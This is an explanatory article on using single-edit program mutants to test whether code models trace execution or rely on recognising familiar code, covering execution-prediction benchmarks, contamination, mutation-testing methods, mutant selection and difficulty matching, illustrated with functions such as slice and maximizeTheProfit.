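# Behaviour-changing program mutations as out-of-distribution tests for code models

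## Predicting a program's output, and what makes a program new to a model

A code model is trained on a vast number of programs, many of them similar. When it correctly predicts what a program returns, it may have followed the program's steps, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of program and given the usual answer. Researchers can tell the two apart with a behaviour-changing mutation, which is one small edit that changes what the program returns. They then ask the model what the edited program returns.

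*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short Python function, `slice`, which takes a list, a start position and an end position. It keeps each element whose position `i` meets the condition `i >= start and i < end`. Python counts positions from zero, so on the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50] with start 2 and end 5, the function keeps positions 2, 3 and 4 and returns [30, 40, 50]. The edited version replaces `i >= start` with `i > start`, so it leaves out position 2 and returns [40, 50].

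Suppose a model recognises this function but does not trace it. The function is named `slice`, its arguments are `start` and `end`, and a Python slice includes its start position and excludes its end, so the model answers [30, 40, 50] for both versions. That answer is correct for the original, so it doesn't show that the model skipped the tracing. For the edited version, the same answer is wrong, and because it matches the original function's output, it suggests that the model relied on recognition. A model that traced the loop position by position would get both right.

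### Execution prediction

The task in this example is execution prediction, which means stating what a program returns for a given input without running it. Yang and colleagues show the model the code and then an assertion, a line of Python stating that the function's result on some input equals some value. Question marks replace the value, and the model fills it in. The prompt also instructs the model to follow the code exactly, even if it is faulty. Without that instruction, a helpful assistant might take the missing equals sign in `slice` for a typo and answer for the program its author presumably meant.

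Items of this kind usually come from two benchmarks. For *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had Code Llama 34B, a code model from Meta, write about 102,000 small functions, each built around one of 69 standard Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. They ran the functions to get the outputs, removed any that needed serious arithmetic or a long memory, and drew 800 at random, each 3 to 13 lines long. The same 800 also serve for the reverse task, finding an input that produces a given output. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the output-prediction task to human-written code. They filtered about 2,000 correct solutions to contest problems on the programming site LeetCode down to 479 items from 85 problems. Both sets remain in use. For example, *More* (2026), which presents a method for training self-improving agents, tracks progress on the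 two together.

Output prediction appeals to testers because the programs are deterministic. Each item has one right answer, and running the code produces it. The task is considered a test of understanding because programmers do it routinely. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) point out in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* that developers predict outputs whenever they diagnose a failure, restructure code or add a feature. Gu and colleagues treat the skill as a minimum that any model working with code should be able to show on simple functions.

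A Python interpreter already does all this perfectly, so testing a language model on it needs a justification. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a good code model should still be able to follow execution as a strong programmer can, which is more a statement of what they want from a model than an argument. The objection has since become stronger. In a pilot for *Codoku* (2026), an agent built on the model GLM 5.2 and allowed to run code solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes. A score is therefore informative only for a model that works without tools. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) gives a narrower and therefore more defensible justification, which is that such a model's score shows which questions about a program it can answer before getting feedback from running the code. Models without tools still make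 errors on programs longer than CRUXEval's. The strongest setting in that study, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, predicted the final output in 93% of cases on inputs that made for a short run, and in 77% when the same programs got inputs that made them run longer.

Execution prediction is also a poor measure of general programming ability. Gu and colleagues found that among base models (models straight from pretraining, without further tuning), scores for writing code and for following it tend to rise together. But tuning Code Llama 34B to produce WizardCoder 34B raised its score on HumanEval, a benchmark of writing short functions from descriptions, from 53.7% to 73.2%, with no significant improvement on CRUXEval. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment at Meta in which training on records of Python executions raised a model's CRUXEval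 output prediction score from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Results on mutants therefore concern a model's ability to follow code, and may reveal little about its ability to write it.

### What a high score on familiar code leaves open

When CRUXEval appeared, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning had the best score on output prediction, about 82%. Two years later, Spiess and colleagues measured 99.1% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They then tested the models on 684 of the same programs with ten new inputs each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on these and GPT-5.2 scored 79.6%. Gemini 3 Pro got every input right for 97% of the programs, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2.

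The two scores of 99.1% clearly did not mean the same thing, though GPT-5.2's is harder to explain. CRUXEval and its answers had been public since early 2024, so the model may have recalled them. The new inputs may also have been harder than the old ones, and Spiess and colleagues ran the model at its default settings, under which it may have reasoned little.

This kind of recall is memorisation, in which a model can reproduce particular material it saw in training. It spoils a test when the test is contaminated, meaning that its items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and write-ups of solutions as copies, and filters that look for matching strings miss these. Researchers have also deliberately put test items into pretraining data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination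 on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews those experiments and concludes that models memorise the items and use them. The problem persists in newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and finds base models that reproduce whole test questions with their reference answers, none of which was in the prompt. Giving no credit for the leaked items cut some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking.

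A model can also be familiar with a kind of problem without having seen the problem itself. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of school arithmetic, where a model that has seen three word problems may have to reason through a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 can treat the next as more of the same. This kind of familiarity describes `slice` better than a leak does, because a model could have learned what slices return even if that exact function had never been published.

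Even after training on a function, a model can still often mispredict its output on new inputs. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 samples from their own generator. Half of the training mixture consisted of functions from the benchmark, paired with different inputs, yet accuracy levelled off below 70%.

The standard defence against contamination is to test a model on problems published after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training. LiveCodeBench records the contest date of every problem for this reason. When asked to write solutions, DeepSeek's 33B base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and close to none from that September. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same months, which makes it unlikely that the problems had simply become harder. On execution prediction, Jain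 and colleagues saw the same decline in DeepSeek's instruction-tuned model as in the base model.

A model can't have trained on a program written after its training cutoff, but it may have trained on many similar ones, because people who enter a contest next month will still write binary searches and running totals. Yang and colleagues suspect that human code from before and after a cutoff draws on the same common patterns. If they are right, a model could score well on recent, uncontaminated code while relying more on recognising familiar patterns than on tracing the program's execution.

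### Two senses of "out of distribution"

So a tester needs programs unlike the ones the model trained on. The usual term for such programs is "out of distribution", which covers two different things.

A program can be new to a model in the sense that its text is very improbable, given how often different kinds of program appear in training data. Yang and colleagues make such programs by drawing them at random from a small purpose-built language of list operations and translating them into Python. One such program is a function named `f1` that drops elements from one list, wraps another list inside a third, and returns something of no evident use. The language allows so many combinations that any particular one is unlikely to have occurred in training data.

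It can also mean that a usual link no longer holds, the link between what a program looks like and what it returns. Write *c* for the features that make a program recognisable (its name, its argument names, the shape of its loop) together with the input, and *y* for the output. The training data support a guess at the output from these features alone:

guess(*c*) = the *y* for which Pr(*y* | *c*) is highest.

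Guessing is useful because the guess matches the true output for most code. A program is out of distribution in this second sense when the two differ, even though the rules of Python haven't changed.

A program can be new in one of these ways and hardly new in the other. The text of `f1` is improbable, but nobody has any expectation of what it returns, so a model that cannot trace it will have no particular wrong answer to fall back on. The mutant of `slice` is nearly the reverse. Its condition, `i > start and i < end`, is common in Python, where many programs select what lies strictly between two bounds, and it is surprising only inside a function with that name. Yang and colleagues use the same phrase for random programs and mutants, but how improbable a single edit makes the text is an empirical question.

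Links of this kind can mislead a model even when no one has edited the program. One CRUXEval function has parameters called `prefix` and `s`, and removes `s` from the front of `prefix`, the opposite of what the names suggest. When `prefix` is "hymi" and `s` is a longer string that begins with "hymi", there is nothing to remove, so the function returns "hymi". GPT-4, reasoning step by step, answered with the rest of the longer string, which would be correct if the function removed `prefix` from the front of `s`. Gu and colleagues think the parameter's name may have misled the model.

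### Mutation testing, and a change of purpose

The edits come from mutation testing, an older technique for measuring how well a test suite catches faults. A test suite is a collection of inputs with their expected outputs, which software engineers use to check a program. If every test passes, either the program is correct or the tests are too weak to reveal its faults. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, plants a fault in each by making one small change to its text, and runs the suite on every copy. Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a paper that Richard Lipton wrote as a student in 1971. The first publications followed in the late 1970s.

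Each altered copy is a mutant, and the rule that produces it is a mutation operator. *Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models* (Khanfir, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of replacing one comparison sign with another, so that `x>0` becomes `x<0`. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output on that test differs from the original's, and a mutant survives if no test in the suite kills it. For `slice`, the test with start 2 and end 5 kills the mutant, but a test with start and end both set to 3 does not, because both versions return an empty list. A suite with only the second test would not detect the fault.

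Some mutants survive every possible test. In a function that finds the largest whole number in a list by keeping the best one so far, changing `>` to `>=` merely makes it replace a number with an equal one, and the result is always the same. This is an equivalent mutant. No procedure can detect all of them, because the general question of whether two programs behave alike is undecidable. Jia and Harman define the mutation score, the grade that a test suite receives, so as to leave them out:

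mutation score = killed mutants ÷ non-equivalent mutants.

The founders of mutation testing relied on two assumptions to explain why tests should catch even a one-symbol fault. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) set out both and partly tested them. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect is the observation that tests that catch very small faults tend to catch larger ones too.

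Mutation testing treats a mutant as a faulty copy of a program and uses it to grade a test suite. Yang and colleagues use the same operators to grade a language model. They treat the mutant as an ordinary program, and the correct answer is whatever it returns when run. The original and the mutant must return different outputs on the chosen input, which resembles the condition for killing a mutant and also excludes equivalent mutants.

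The change of purpose affects what makes a good mutant. Khanfir and colleagues object that fixed rules often yield unnatural code, unlike anything a developer would write, and they use a language model to produce more natural faults. But unnatural code is useful for testing whether a model can handle unfamiliar programs. The competent programmer hypothesis is a problem for such a test, because if mutants resemble the mistakes that good programmers make, then public code contains a fair number of similar mistakes, and models have trained on them.

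## How a mutated test program is made

Yang and colleagues pair each program with one input, then search for a single edit to the program that changes its output on that input. They ran this search on three collections of short Python programs: list functions that GPT-4o wrote, including `slice`; list programs drawn at random from the purpose-built language; and solutions that people submitted to LeetCode contests.

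### Five kinds of edit

The edits fall into five classes. An arithmetic edit replaces one arithmetic operator with another, so that `a + b` becomes `a - b`. This changes the program's data, but it changes control flow (which lines run, and in what order) only if the changed value later reaches a condition or sets the length of a loop. One of the LeetCode solutions computes the most a seller can earn from non-overlapping offers on a row of houses. Replacing `y += 1` with `y -= 1` raises its answer from 3 to 4. The edit also makes `y` equal to -1 for the first offer, and the program then uses `y` as a list index. A negative index would be an error in many languages, but Python counts it from the end of the list, so the mutant runs to completion.

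A relational edit changes a comparison, for example `a < b` to `a <= b`. These two conditions differ only when `a` equals `b`, and the program then takes a branch it would have skipped or repeats a loop once more. A logical edit changes how two conditions combine, for example `a and b` to `a or b`. This changes the result whenever exactly one of the conditions holds, which is usually far more common than two values being equal. Both kinds of edit change the control flow, which in turn changes the data.

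Replacing one keyword with another, such as `continue` with `break`, also changes control flow. `continue` skips the rest of the current pass through a loop, while `break` ends the loop. Suppose a loop adds up the numbers in [4, -1, 6] and uses `continue` to skip negative ones. The total is 10. With `break`, the loop stops at -1 and the total is 4.

The last class changes a number written in the code, such as 1 to 0. The edit changes data if the number is a list position or a starting value, and changes how often a loop runs if the number is the loop's limit. In one of the random list programs, changing a position from 3 to 2 makes the function pick the neighbouring element and return [3] instead of [1].

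None of these example edits adds or removes a line. Yang and colleagues print one example for each class but no complete list of replacements, so it is unclear from their paper whether `<` can also become, say, `>` or `==`. For `slice`, the answer affects how many mutants compete.

### Choosing one mutant for each program

Call the program P and its input x. The procedure applies every available edit to P separately, which gives a set of candidates that each differ from P in one place. It then runs each candidate P′ on x and keeps it only if

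P′ runs on x without an error, and P′(x) ≠ P(x).

A candidate made from binary search, another of the list functions, can fail the first half of this test. Binary search looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be, and the code initially sets the right end of that range to `len(lst) - 1`, the last position. If the minus becomes a plus, a search for 9 in [1, 3, 5] tries to read position 3. The list's last position is 2, so Python stops with an error.

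A candidate can also run forever. In the same function, changing `left = mid + 1` to `left = mid - 1` makes the search for 9 examine the same element again and again. The published procedure has no rule for this, so anyone who implements it needs a time limit. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) set one in *SCRBench*, where they altered a different collection of short programs. They had noticed that a loop counter that goes down instead of up may never reach its end value.

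The paper's pseudocode for the filter has a misplaced bracket. Read literally, it removes a candidate only if the candidate both crashes and gives a different output, so it would keep every mutant whose output matches the original's. The paper's text states the rule correctly. The later measurements depend on the correct rule because they count how often a model gives the other version's output, and that count is meaningless if the two outputs are the same.

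Several candidates usually remain. The procedure keeps the mutant whose line coverage on x is most similar to the original's. This is meant to keep the program's complexity roughly constant, and especially to avoid mutants that have become trivial, such as one that returns on its second line because the condition on its first is now always true. The procedure breaks ties at random.

When a pair has no usable mutant, Yang and colleagues drop the original too, so that every original in the test has exactly one mutant. They do not report how many pairs they dropped, and the losses may not be random. Because they select a mutant for each pair, a list function that comes with three inputs can end up with three different mutants.

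### The selection worked on `slice`

The condition in `slice` is `i >= start and i < end`, and the input is the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50] with start 2 and end 5. The function contains no arithmetic operators, numbers, `continue` or `break`, so the procedure can only edit `>=`, `and` and `<`.

Suppose each operator can only be replaced by its nearest alternative. Changing `i < end` to `i <= end` still gives [30, 40, 50], because the last position in the list is 4 and `i` never reaches 5, so the procedure rejects this mutant. Changing `and` to `or` makes the function return the whole list, since every position is either at least 2 or below 5. Changing `i >= start` to `i > start` gives [40, 50]. The last two mutants both run every line that the original runs, so they tie on coverage and each has a one in two chance of being selected. The published mutant is the one with `i > start`.

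If any comparison sign may replace any other, there are eleven candidates, and the coverage rule has some work to do.

| Edited part | Output | Does the line that adds an element run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i > start` | [40, 50] | yes | tied |
| `i <= start` | [10, 20, 30] | yes | tied |
| `i < start` | [10, 20] | yes | tied |
| `i == start` | [30] | yes | tied |
| `i != start` | [10, 20, 40, 50] | yes | tied |
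| `or` for `and` | [10, 20, 30, 40, 50] | yes | tied |
| `i <= end` | [30, 40, 50] | yes | rejected, same output |
| `i != end` | [30, 40, 50] | yes | rejected, same output |
| `i > end` | [] | no | loses on coverage |
| `i >= end` | [] | no | loses on coverage |
| `i == end` | [] | no | loses on coverage |

The three mutants that return an empty list never reach the line that adds an element, so they run only four of the five lines in the function's body. The choice is therefore among the six mutants that run all five, each with a one in six chance. These six tie because line coverage records only whether a line runs, not how often. Counting repetitions would break the tie, because `i <= start` is the only one of the six that adds an element three times, as the original does.

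### Why one input is enough, and what it costs

Equivalent mutants are a long-standing problem in mutation testing, and estimates of how common they are vary. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39% of all mutants, while *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites 5% to 20%. No procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant, so testers use imperfect detectors. Shu and colleagues compared thirteen language models with ten older techniques on 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants, each paired with its original program. The language models detected equivalent mutants better, at least after fine-tuning on labelled pairs, while models that were only prompted did worse.

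Yang and colleagues need no detector, because they only have to show that two programs are not equivalent. This is easier than showing equivalence, which no finite amount of testing can establish in general because it is a claim about every possible input. A tester can show that two programs are not equivalent by running both and finding one input on which their outputs differ. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) rely on the same fact in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*. Their tool writes new tests for Meta's apps, and an engineer reviewing a test sees only a mutant that the test has already distinguished from the original, so engineers don't have to examine equivalent mutants.

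A check that Kiele and colleagues made by hand shows how hard the other direction is. They used two sets of programming tasks, one with 80 times as many tests as the original benchmark and the other with 35 times as many. A language model wrote a mutant for each task, and 65 of the mutants passed every test. Only 9 of these were equivalent. Another 49 contained real faults that the tests had missed, and 7 differed from the original only where the task description was unclear. For example, one task was to count how often a piece of text occurs inside a longer one, and no test used an empty piece of text.

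The shortcut can discard mutants that are not equivalent to the original program. In `slice`, it discards `i <= end` because the mutant and the original return the same result on the one input used. With `end` set to 3 instead of 5, however, the original returns [30] and the mutant returns [30, 40]. Edits that matter only in rare cases will therefore seldom get into the test unless the input happens to be one of those cases, and the surviving mutants will tend to be edits with frequent effects. This loses little for programs like `slice`, where other edits are available, but a program with only two or three places to edit may lose its only mutant and be left out of the test.

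The guarantee also covers only the chosen input. A tester who wanted ten inputs for each mutant, as Spiess and colleagues had for each CRUXEval program, would have to run the original program and the mutant on each input and discard any input for which both give the same output.

### How many usable mutants the rules produce

Rule-based tools can make many mutants. Kiele and colleagues ran one such tool, mutmut for Python, on HumanEval and on MBPP, a benchmark of short introductory programs. With its default settings, mutmut made around 18 mutants per HumanEval task and 9 per MBPP task. The researchers ran each mutant on the benchmark's own tests, which has only a few per task, and then ran the mutants that passed on the enlarged suite.

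| What became of the mutant | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile, or ran out of time | 1,063 (37%) | 1,516 (44%) |
| Ran, but failed one of the original tests | 1,473 (52%) | 1,519 (44%) |
| Passed those and failed in the enlarged suite | 126 (4%) | 195 (6%) |
| Passed everything | 179 (6%) | 197 (6%) |
| Total | 2,841 | 3,427 |

This is a low yield for Kiele and colleagues, who want mutants that expose gaps in a test suite. Only those in the third row do so, because a mutant that fails one of the original tests is already caught. A test of language models can use any mutant that runs and returns a different output from the original on a known input, even if a test suite would easily catch it, so the second and third rows both count. Together they make up 56% of the HumanEval mutants and 50% of the MBPP ones, or nearly ten per HumanEval task and between four and five per MBPP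 task. The number for any single input is lower, since a mutant may differ from the original on one test and agree with it on another.

### Wider rules and several edits

Five classes of operator is a small set. According to *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024), standard tools also limit their operators, because each extra one adds mutants that must be run separately against the test suite and gives developers more results to look through. StrykerJS, a widely used JavaScript tool, can make only 20 kinds of change to function calls, such as replacing a check on how a text starts with a check on how it ends. It cannot in general replace one function with another, although programmers do call the wrong function by mistake.

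Much of this reasoning doesn't apply when the goal is to test a language model. The programs are short, each candidate has to run only once, on one input, and nobody inspects the rejects. A wider set of operators would then take little extra computing, though many of its mutants would be useless. In *Neural Change Prediction*, Plein, Zidane and colleagues (2026) altered the programs in QuixBugs, a benchmark of 40 small Python programs. The tool they used can also convert a value to another type, change an assignment, change the arguments of a function call, or delete a condition. Of 5,241 samples from single edits to programs with simple inputs, 2,065 ran successfully. For programs whose inputs are more complex objects, such as graphs, 64 of 395 did. Type errors were by far the most common failure, as one would expect from rules that convert types and alter arguments.

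Saghatchian and colleagues start from 418 MBPP programs and apply an operator at every place where it fits. For example, one operator swaps all plus and minus signs, and another flips the direction of every comparison. On `slice`, flipping both comparisons gives `i <= start and i > end`, which no position satisfies, so the function returns an empty list. The coverage rule of Yang and colleagues would choose any of the six tied mutants over this one. Changing a whole program at once is simple to automate and gives one definite result per operator, but it is more likely to break the program's behaviour than to change it slightly.

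Saghatchian and colleagues also apply up to five changes in sequence, of which at most one alters behaviour. The others preserve it, for instance by renaming a variable, adding an unused assignment, or rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop. They allow only one altering change because they want to ask a model which change altered the behaviour, and with two there would be no single answer. The sequences yield 67,658 pairs of original and altered programs. Nearly nine in ten pairs involve three or more changes.

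When every edit can alter behaviour, the number of mutants grows even faster. A program with 18 possible edits in 18 different places has 153 mutants with two edits and 816 with three. Plein and colleagues collected 38,026 successful samples from mutants with two edits, and for mutants with three edits they kept at most 2,500 per program to limit the total.

Several edits can also cancel out. In `slice`, changing `and` to `or` returns the whole list, and changing `i < end` to `i == end` returns an empty one. With both changes, the condition becomes `i >= start or i == end`, which keeps positions 2, 3 and 4 and returns [30, 40, 50], as the original does. The output filter would catch this case, but it would not help identify why a model gave a wrong answer on a program with three edits, since the model could have overlooked any one or two of them. Using a single edit avoids this ambiguity.

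### Mutants that language models write

A language model can make changes that nobody has written a rule for. Tip and colleagues' tool cuts a fragment out of the code, such as a loop condition or the arguments of a call, and asks a model for three faulty replacements. In one JavaScript library, the model replaced a function that drops the minus sign from a number with one that rounds it, an edit that StrykerJS cannot make. Kiele and colleagues also showed the model the existing tests and asked it to write a fault that those tests would miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 88% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 12% when it did not see the tests, while the tests missed 4% of mutmut's mutants. Someone testing language models could use this method to get edits whose effects are easy to miss, but would have to take the input from the enlarged suite, because the original and mutated programs agree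 on the original tests.

The output of these methods needs more cleaning. Of the 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests in Foster and colleagues' study, a quarter were identical to the original code. In a sample of 381 that they checked by hand, 36% were equivalent, compared with the 10% to 15% that they give as typical of rule-based tools. In most of the equivalent mutants, the model had only inserted a comment, which sometimes described a bug that did not exist. Tip and colleagues inspected mutants that had survived their packages' tests and found 20% of them equivalent. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, treat equivalent mutants as rare enough to ignore once duplicates are removed, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their own method, which shows the model similar bugs from real projects and fine-tunes it on realistic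 mutants, does produce code that compiles more often, at 90% of its Java mutants compared with 78% for Tip and colleagues' tool.

Running each mutant once on the chosen input removes equivalent mutants and those that crash, however they were made, so in a test of execution prediction they mainly waste computation. Large edits are a more serious problem. Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, change one word in a task description and have GPT-3.5 write a program for the new description. For example, changing "even" to "odd" turned a function that sorts the elements at even positions of a list into one that sorts those at odd positions. Of 2,357 programs, 2,144 compiled and 1,524 behaved differently from the original on at least one test. But they differed from the original by about 69 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for mutants from μBERT, a tool that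 replaces one token at a time with a language model's guess. If a model predicts the original's output correctly but not the mutant's, the mutant may just be a harder program, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of one small change.

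## How far the edit preserves complexity

A single small edit can also make a program harder to trace, or easier, even though the text hardly changes. Suppose a model gets 90% of the originals right and 70% of their mutants. The gap of 20 points is then the sum of two effects:

gap = effect of unfamiliarity + effect of unequal difficulty.

The gap between a model's scores on the original programs and on the mutants equals the effect of unfamiliarity only if the two versions are equally hard. If the mutants are harder on average, the gap overstates how much the model relies on recognition, and if they are easier, the gap understates it. Individual pairs don't have to match exactly, because small differences in difficulty tend to cancel over a few hundred pairs unless the edits mostly shift it in the same direction.

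Yang and colleagues guard against this with the coverage rule, which favours a mutant that runs nearly the same lines as the original. For example, a binary search for 5 in [1, 3, 5] finds it at position 2 on the second pass through the loop and runs seven different lines. If an edit changes the loop condition `left <= right` to `left > right`, the loop never starts, and the function runs three lines and returns -1, its answer for a missing value. A model can get this right with almost no tracing. The coverage rule passes over such a mutant if another candidate still searches the list. But the rule only ranks the candidates and sets no minimum, so it will select a trivial mutant when no other candidate passes the filter.

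### What the edit and the coverage rule control

Several properties can make a program harder to trace, and a one-token edit preserves only those that belong to the text. The number of lines stays the same, and the branching structure stays nearly the same. The usual measure of branching is cyclomatic complexity, which is 1 plus the number of decision points, counting each `if`, `for`, `while`, `and` and `or`. `slice` has one loop, one `if` and one `and`, so its complexity is 4, and it stays 4 when `>=` becomes `>` or `and` becomes `or`.

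The remaining properties belong to the program's run on a particular input, and the edit can change all of them.

| Property | Does a one-token edit fix it? | Does the coverage rule control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | yes | already fixed |
| Branching structure | yes, except for where `break` or `continue` leads | already fixed |
| Lines covered | no | yes, as far as the candidates allow |
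| Steps executed | no | no |
| Decisions on the path | no | no |
| Size of the values, including the output | no | no |
| Use of unusual language rules | no | no |

A step here means one line run once, so a line inside a loop counts again on every pass. Yang and colleagues left out LeetCode solutions with more than 1,000 bytecode operations, the basic instructions that Python runs. They describe no such limit for the mutants, so a mutant could exceed 1,000 operations if its edit makes a loop run longer.

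The three example pairs in their appendix show how much the match can vary. Each cell in this table gives the original's number or output first. The conditions are the comparisons that Python evaluates in `if` and `while` lines.

| Program and edit | Steps | Conditions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random list program, position 3 to 2 | 16, 16 | 2, 2 | [1], [3] |
| `slice`, `>=` to `>` | 16, 15 | 8, 7 | [30, 40, 50], [40, 50] |
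| `maximizeTheProfit`, `y += 1` to `y -= 1` | 31, 25 | 7, 5 | 3, 4 |

### A mutant that is shorter but stranger

The two versions of `maximizeTheProfit`, the LeetCode program about selling houses, match least well. The input is a row of five houses, numbered from 0, and three offers: house 0 for a price of 1, houses 0 to 2 for 2, and houses 1 to 3 for 2. The seller earns the most, 3, by accepting the offers for house 0 and for houses 1 to 3.

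The program keeps a list `f` of six numbers, all initially 0, where `f[k]` will hold the most that the first `k` houses can earn. It processes the offers in order of their last house, `y`. For each offer, it adds 1 to `y`, and an inner loop copies the best total so far forward to position `y`. If accepting the offer gives a higher total, the program stores that total there instead.

The inner loop's counter starts at 0 and never resets. For each offer, it advances until it reaches `y`. In the original, `y` becomes 1, 3 and 4, so the loop body runs four times in total. In the mutant, `y` becomes -1, 1 and 2, so it runs twice. Both versions run every line of the function, so their line coverage is identical.

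The mutant is therefore shorter to trace, but for the offer on house 0 it stores a total in `f[-1]`, which is `f[5]`. Programmers often write `-1` on purpose to get the end of a list, but calculations that accidentally produce a negative position are less common. A model that predicts an error here will get the mutant wrong, and one that treats position -1 as position 0 will answer 5. A model that ignores the assignment will still answer 4, because the stored total is only 1 and the function returns the largest number in the list. It is unclear which version would be harder for a model.

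### How much these properties affect accuracy

The properties of the text affect how accurate models are, so it is useful that the edit keeps them the same. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models for the final values of all the variables in programs written in a small version of C. One set, translated from contest solutions, had a median of 106 lines and 180 executed steps. Another set, from a random generator, had a median of 794 lines but only 190 steps. GPT-5-mini got 94% of the translated programs right and 57% of the generated ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91% and 73%. The runs were about equally long, so most of the drop in accuracy presumably came from the longer and more tangled text, although the generated programs also made more assignments.

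In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) sorted 300 Python functions into three bands by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which had to answer without reasoning steps, correctly predicted 94% of outputs in the lowest band and 53% in the highest. But every function in the highest band came from LeetCode or a benchmark chosen for its difficulty, and none in the lowest band did, so the drop may partly reflect where the code came from.

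Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, drew all their programs from one large collection and found a much weaker relation. They asked models whether a stated output was correct, then used about 300 measures, computed without running the program, to predict which answers would be right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best selection of measures scored 0.63, and most of that came from code length. A small language model trained on the raw code, inputs and outputs scored 0.86. The usual measures therefore missed much of what makes a program hard for a model, and two programs that match on all of them can still differ in difficulty.

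They probably also miss what happens when the program runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on longer-running inputs, described earlier, is good evidence for this because the programs stayed the same. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions made in loops, one for each pass through a loop and one for each part of a condition inside it, so a loop containing an `if` with a two-part condition makes three decisions on each pass. Across 14 models, mean accuracy was 58.5% with at most one decision and 55.5% with two or three. It stayed between 45% and 48% from four decisions to 27, and fell to 33.7% above that.

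The number of decisions in a run is only weakly related to whether models predict it correctly. Given a random correct prediction and a random incorrect one, the incorrect one is more likely to have come from the run with more decisions, but only by about 13 percentage points. The groups also contain different programs, and the group above 27 decisions has only 75. By this count, `maximizeTheProfit` makes seven decisions in the original and five in the mutant. Models averaged 48% on runs with six or seven decisions and 45% on runs with five, so we can't tell from a difference of this size which version is easier. That conclusion would not extend to an edit that makes a loop run 50 times instead of five.

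Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, because its correct answers tended to come from runs with more decisions, but it made few errors, so the evidence for this is thin. *DuET* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes code or pseudocode for a problem and then traces it to predict a test's output. The paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, became less accurate as runs grew longer, but that its tracing of pseudocode remained effective up to about 100 steps. Both versions of `maximizeTheProfit` take well under 100 steps.

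Code from real projects is a harder test, even for the strongest of these models. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) sorted problems into a simpler and a more complex group by nine measures, including nesting, calls to outside libraries and the number of variables. Averaged over ten model settings, accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 72% in the simpler group to 36% in the more complex one. Gemini 3 Pro, set to a low reasoning effort, fell from 77% to 42%, even though the number of decisions had little effect on its accuracy in short functions.

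All the problems in the complex group came from real projects, and many involve several methods and large custom objects, so the drop has more than one cause. Nested loops and conditions gave the models the most trouble. For Gemini 3 Pro at its higher effort, output correctness had a correlation of -0.57 with nesting depth and -0.59 with the number of simple variables (such as numbers and strings), and a one-token edit changes neither measure.

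Two of the errors Liu and colleagues print involve details that an edit can change. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly calculated how many times a loop would run but started its counter at 1, when the code started it at 2. In the other, a function that begins by checking for `nan` ("not a number") received that value as input. Gemini 3 Pro treated it as an ordinary finite number, skipped the branch and gave the wrong output.

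Thimmaiah and colleagues tested the effect of unusual rules directly, using more extreme ones. They gave the models a written definition of the language that swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on short human-written programs fell from nearly 100% to 79%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most three points. Several weaker models that had scored above 80% under the normal rules fell below 5%. A negative list position is ordinary Python and should be much easier to handle than swapped symbols, but an edit that introduces one could still cause a weaker model to make more mistakes for reasons unrelated to recognition.

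### A stricter match and its cost

The procedure already runs every candidate once, so it could record more about each run at little expense. A stricter version would keep a mutant P′ only if its output differs from the original's and three quantities are equal:

steps(P′, x) = steps(P, x)

decisions(P′, x) = decisions(P, x)

length(P′(x)) = length(P(x))

For `maximizeTheProfit`, this rule rejects the published mutant. At least three other single edits would pass.

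| Edit | Output | Steps | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 3 | 31 | |
| `y += 1` to `y -= 1` (published) | 4 | 25 | uses position -1 for one offer |
| `f[x - 1]` to `f[x + 1]` | 5 | 31 | none |
| `x += 1` to `x -= 1` | 2 | 31 | reads a negative position for every offer |
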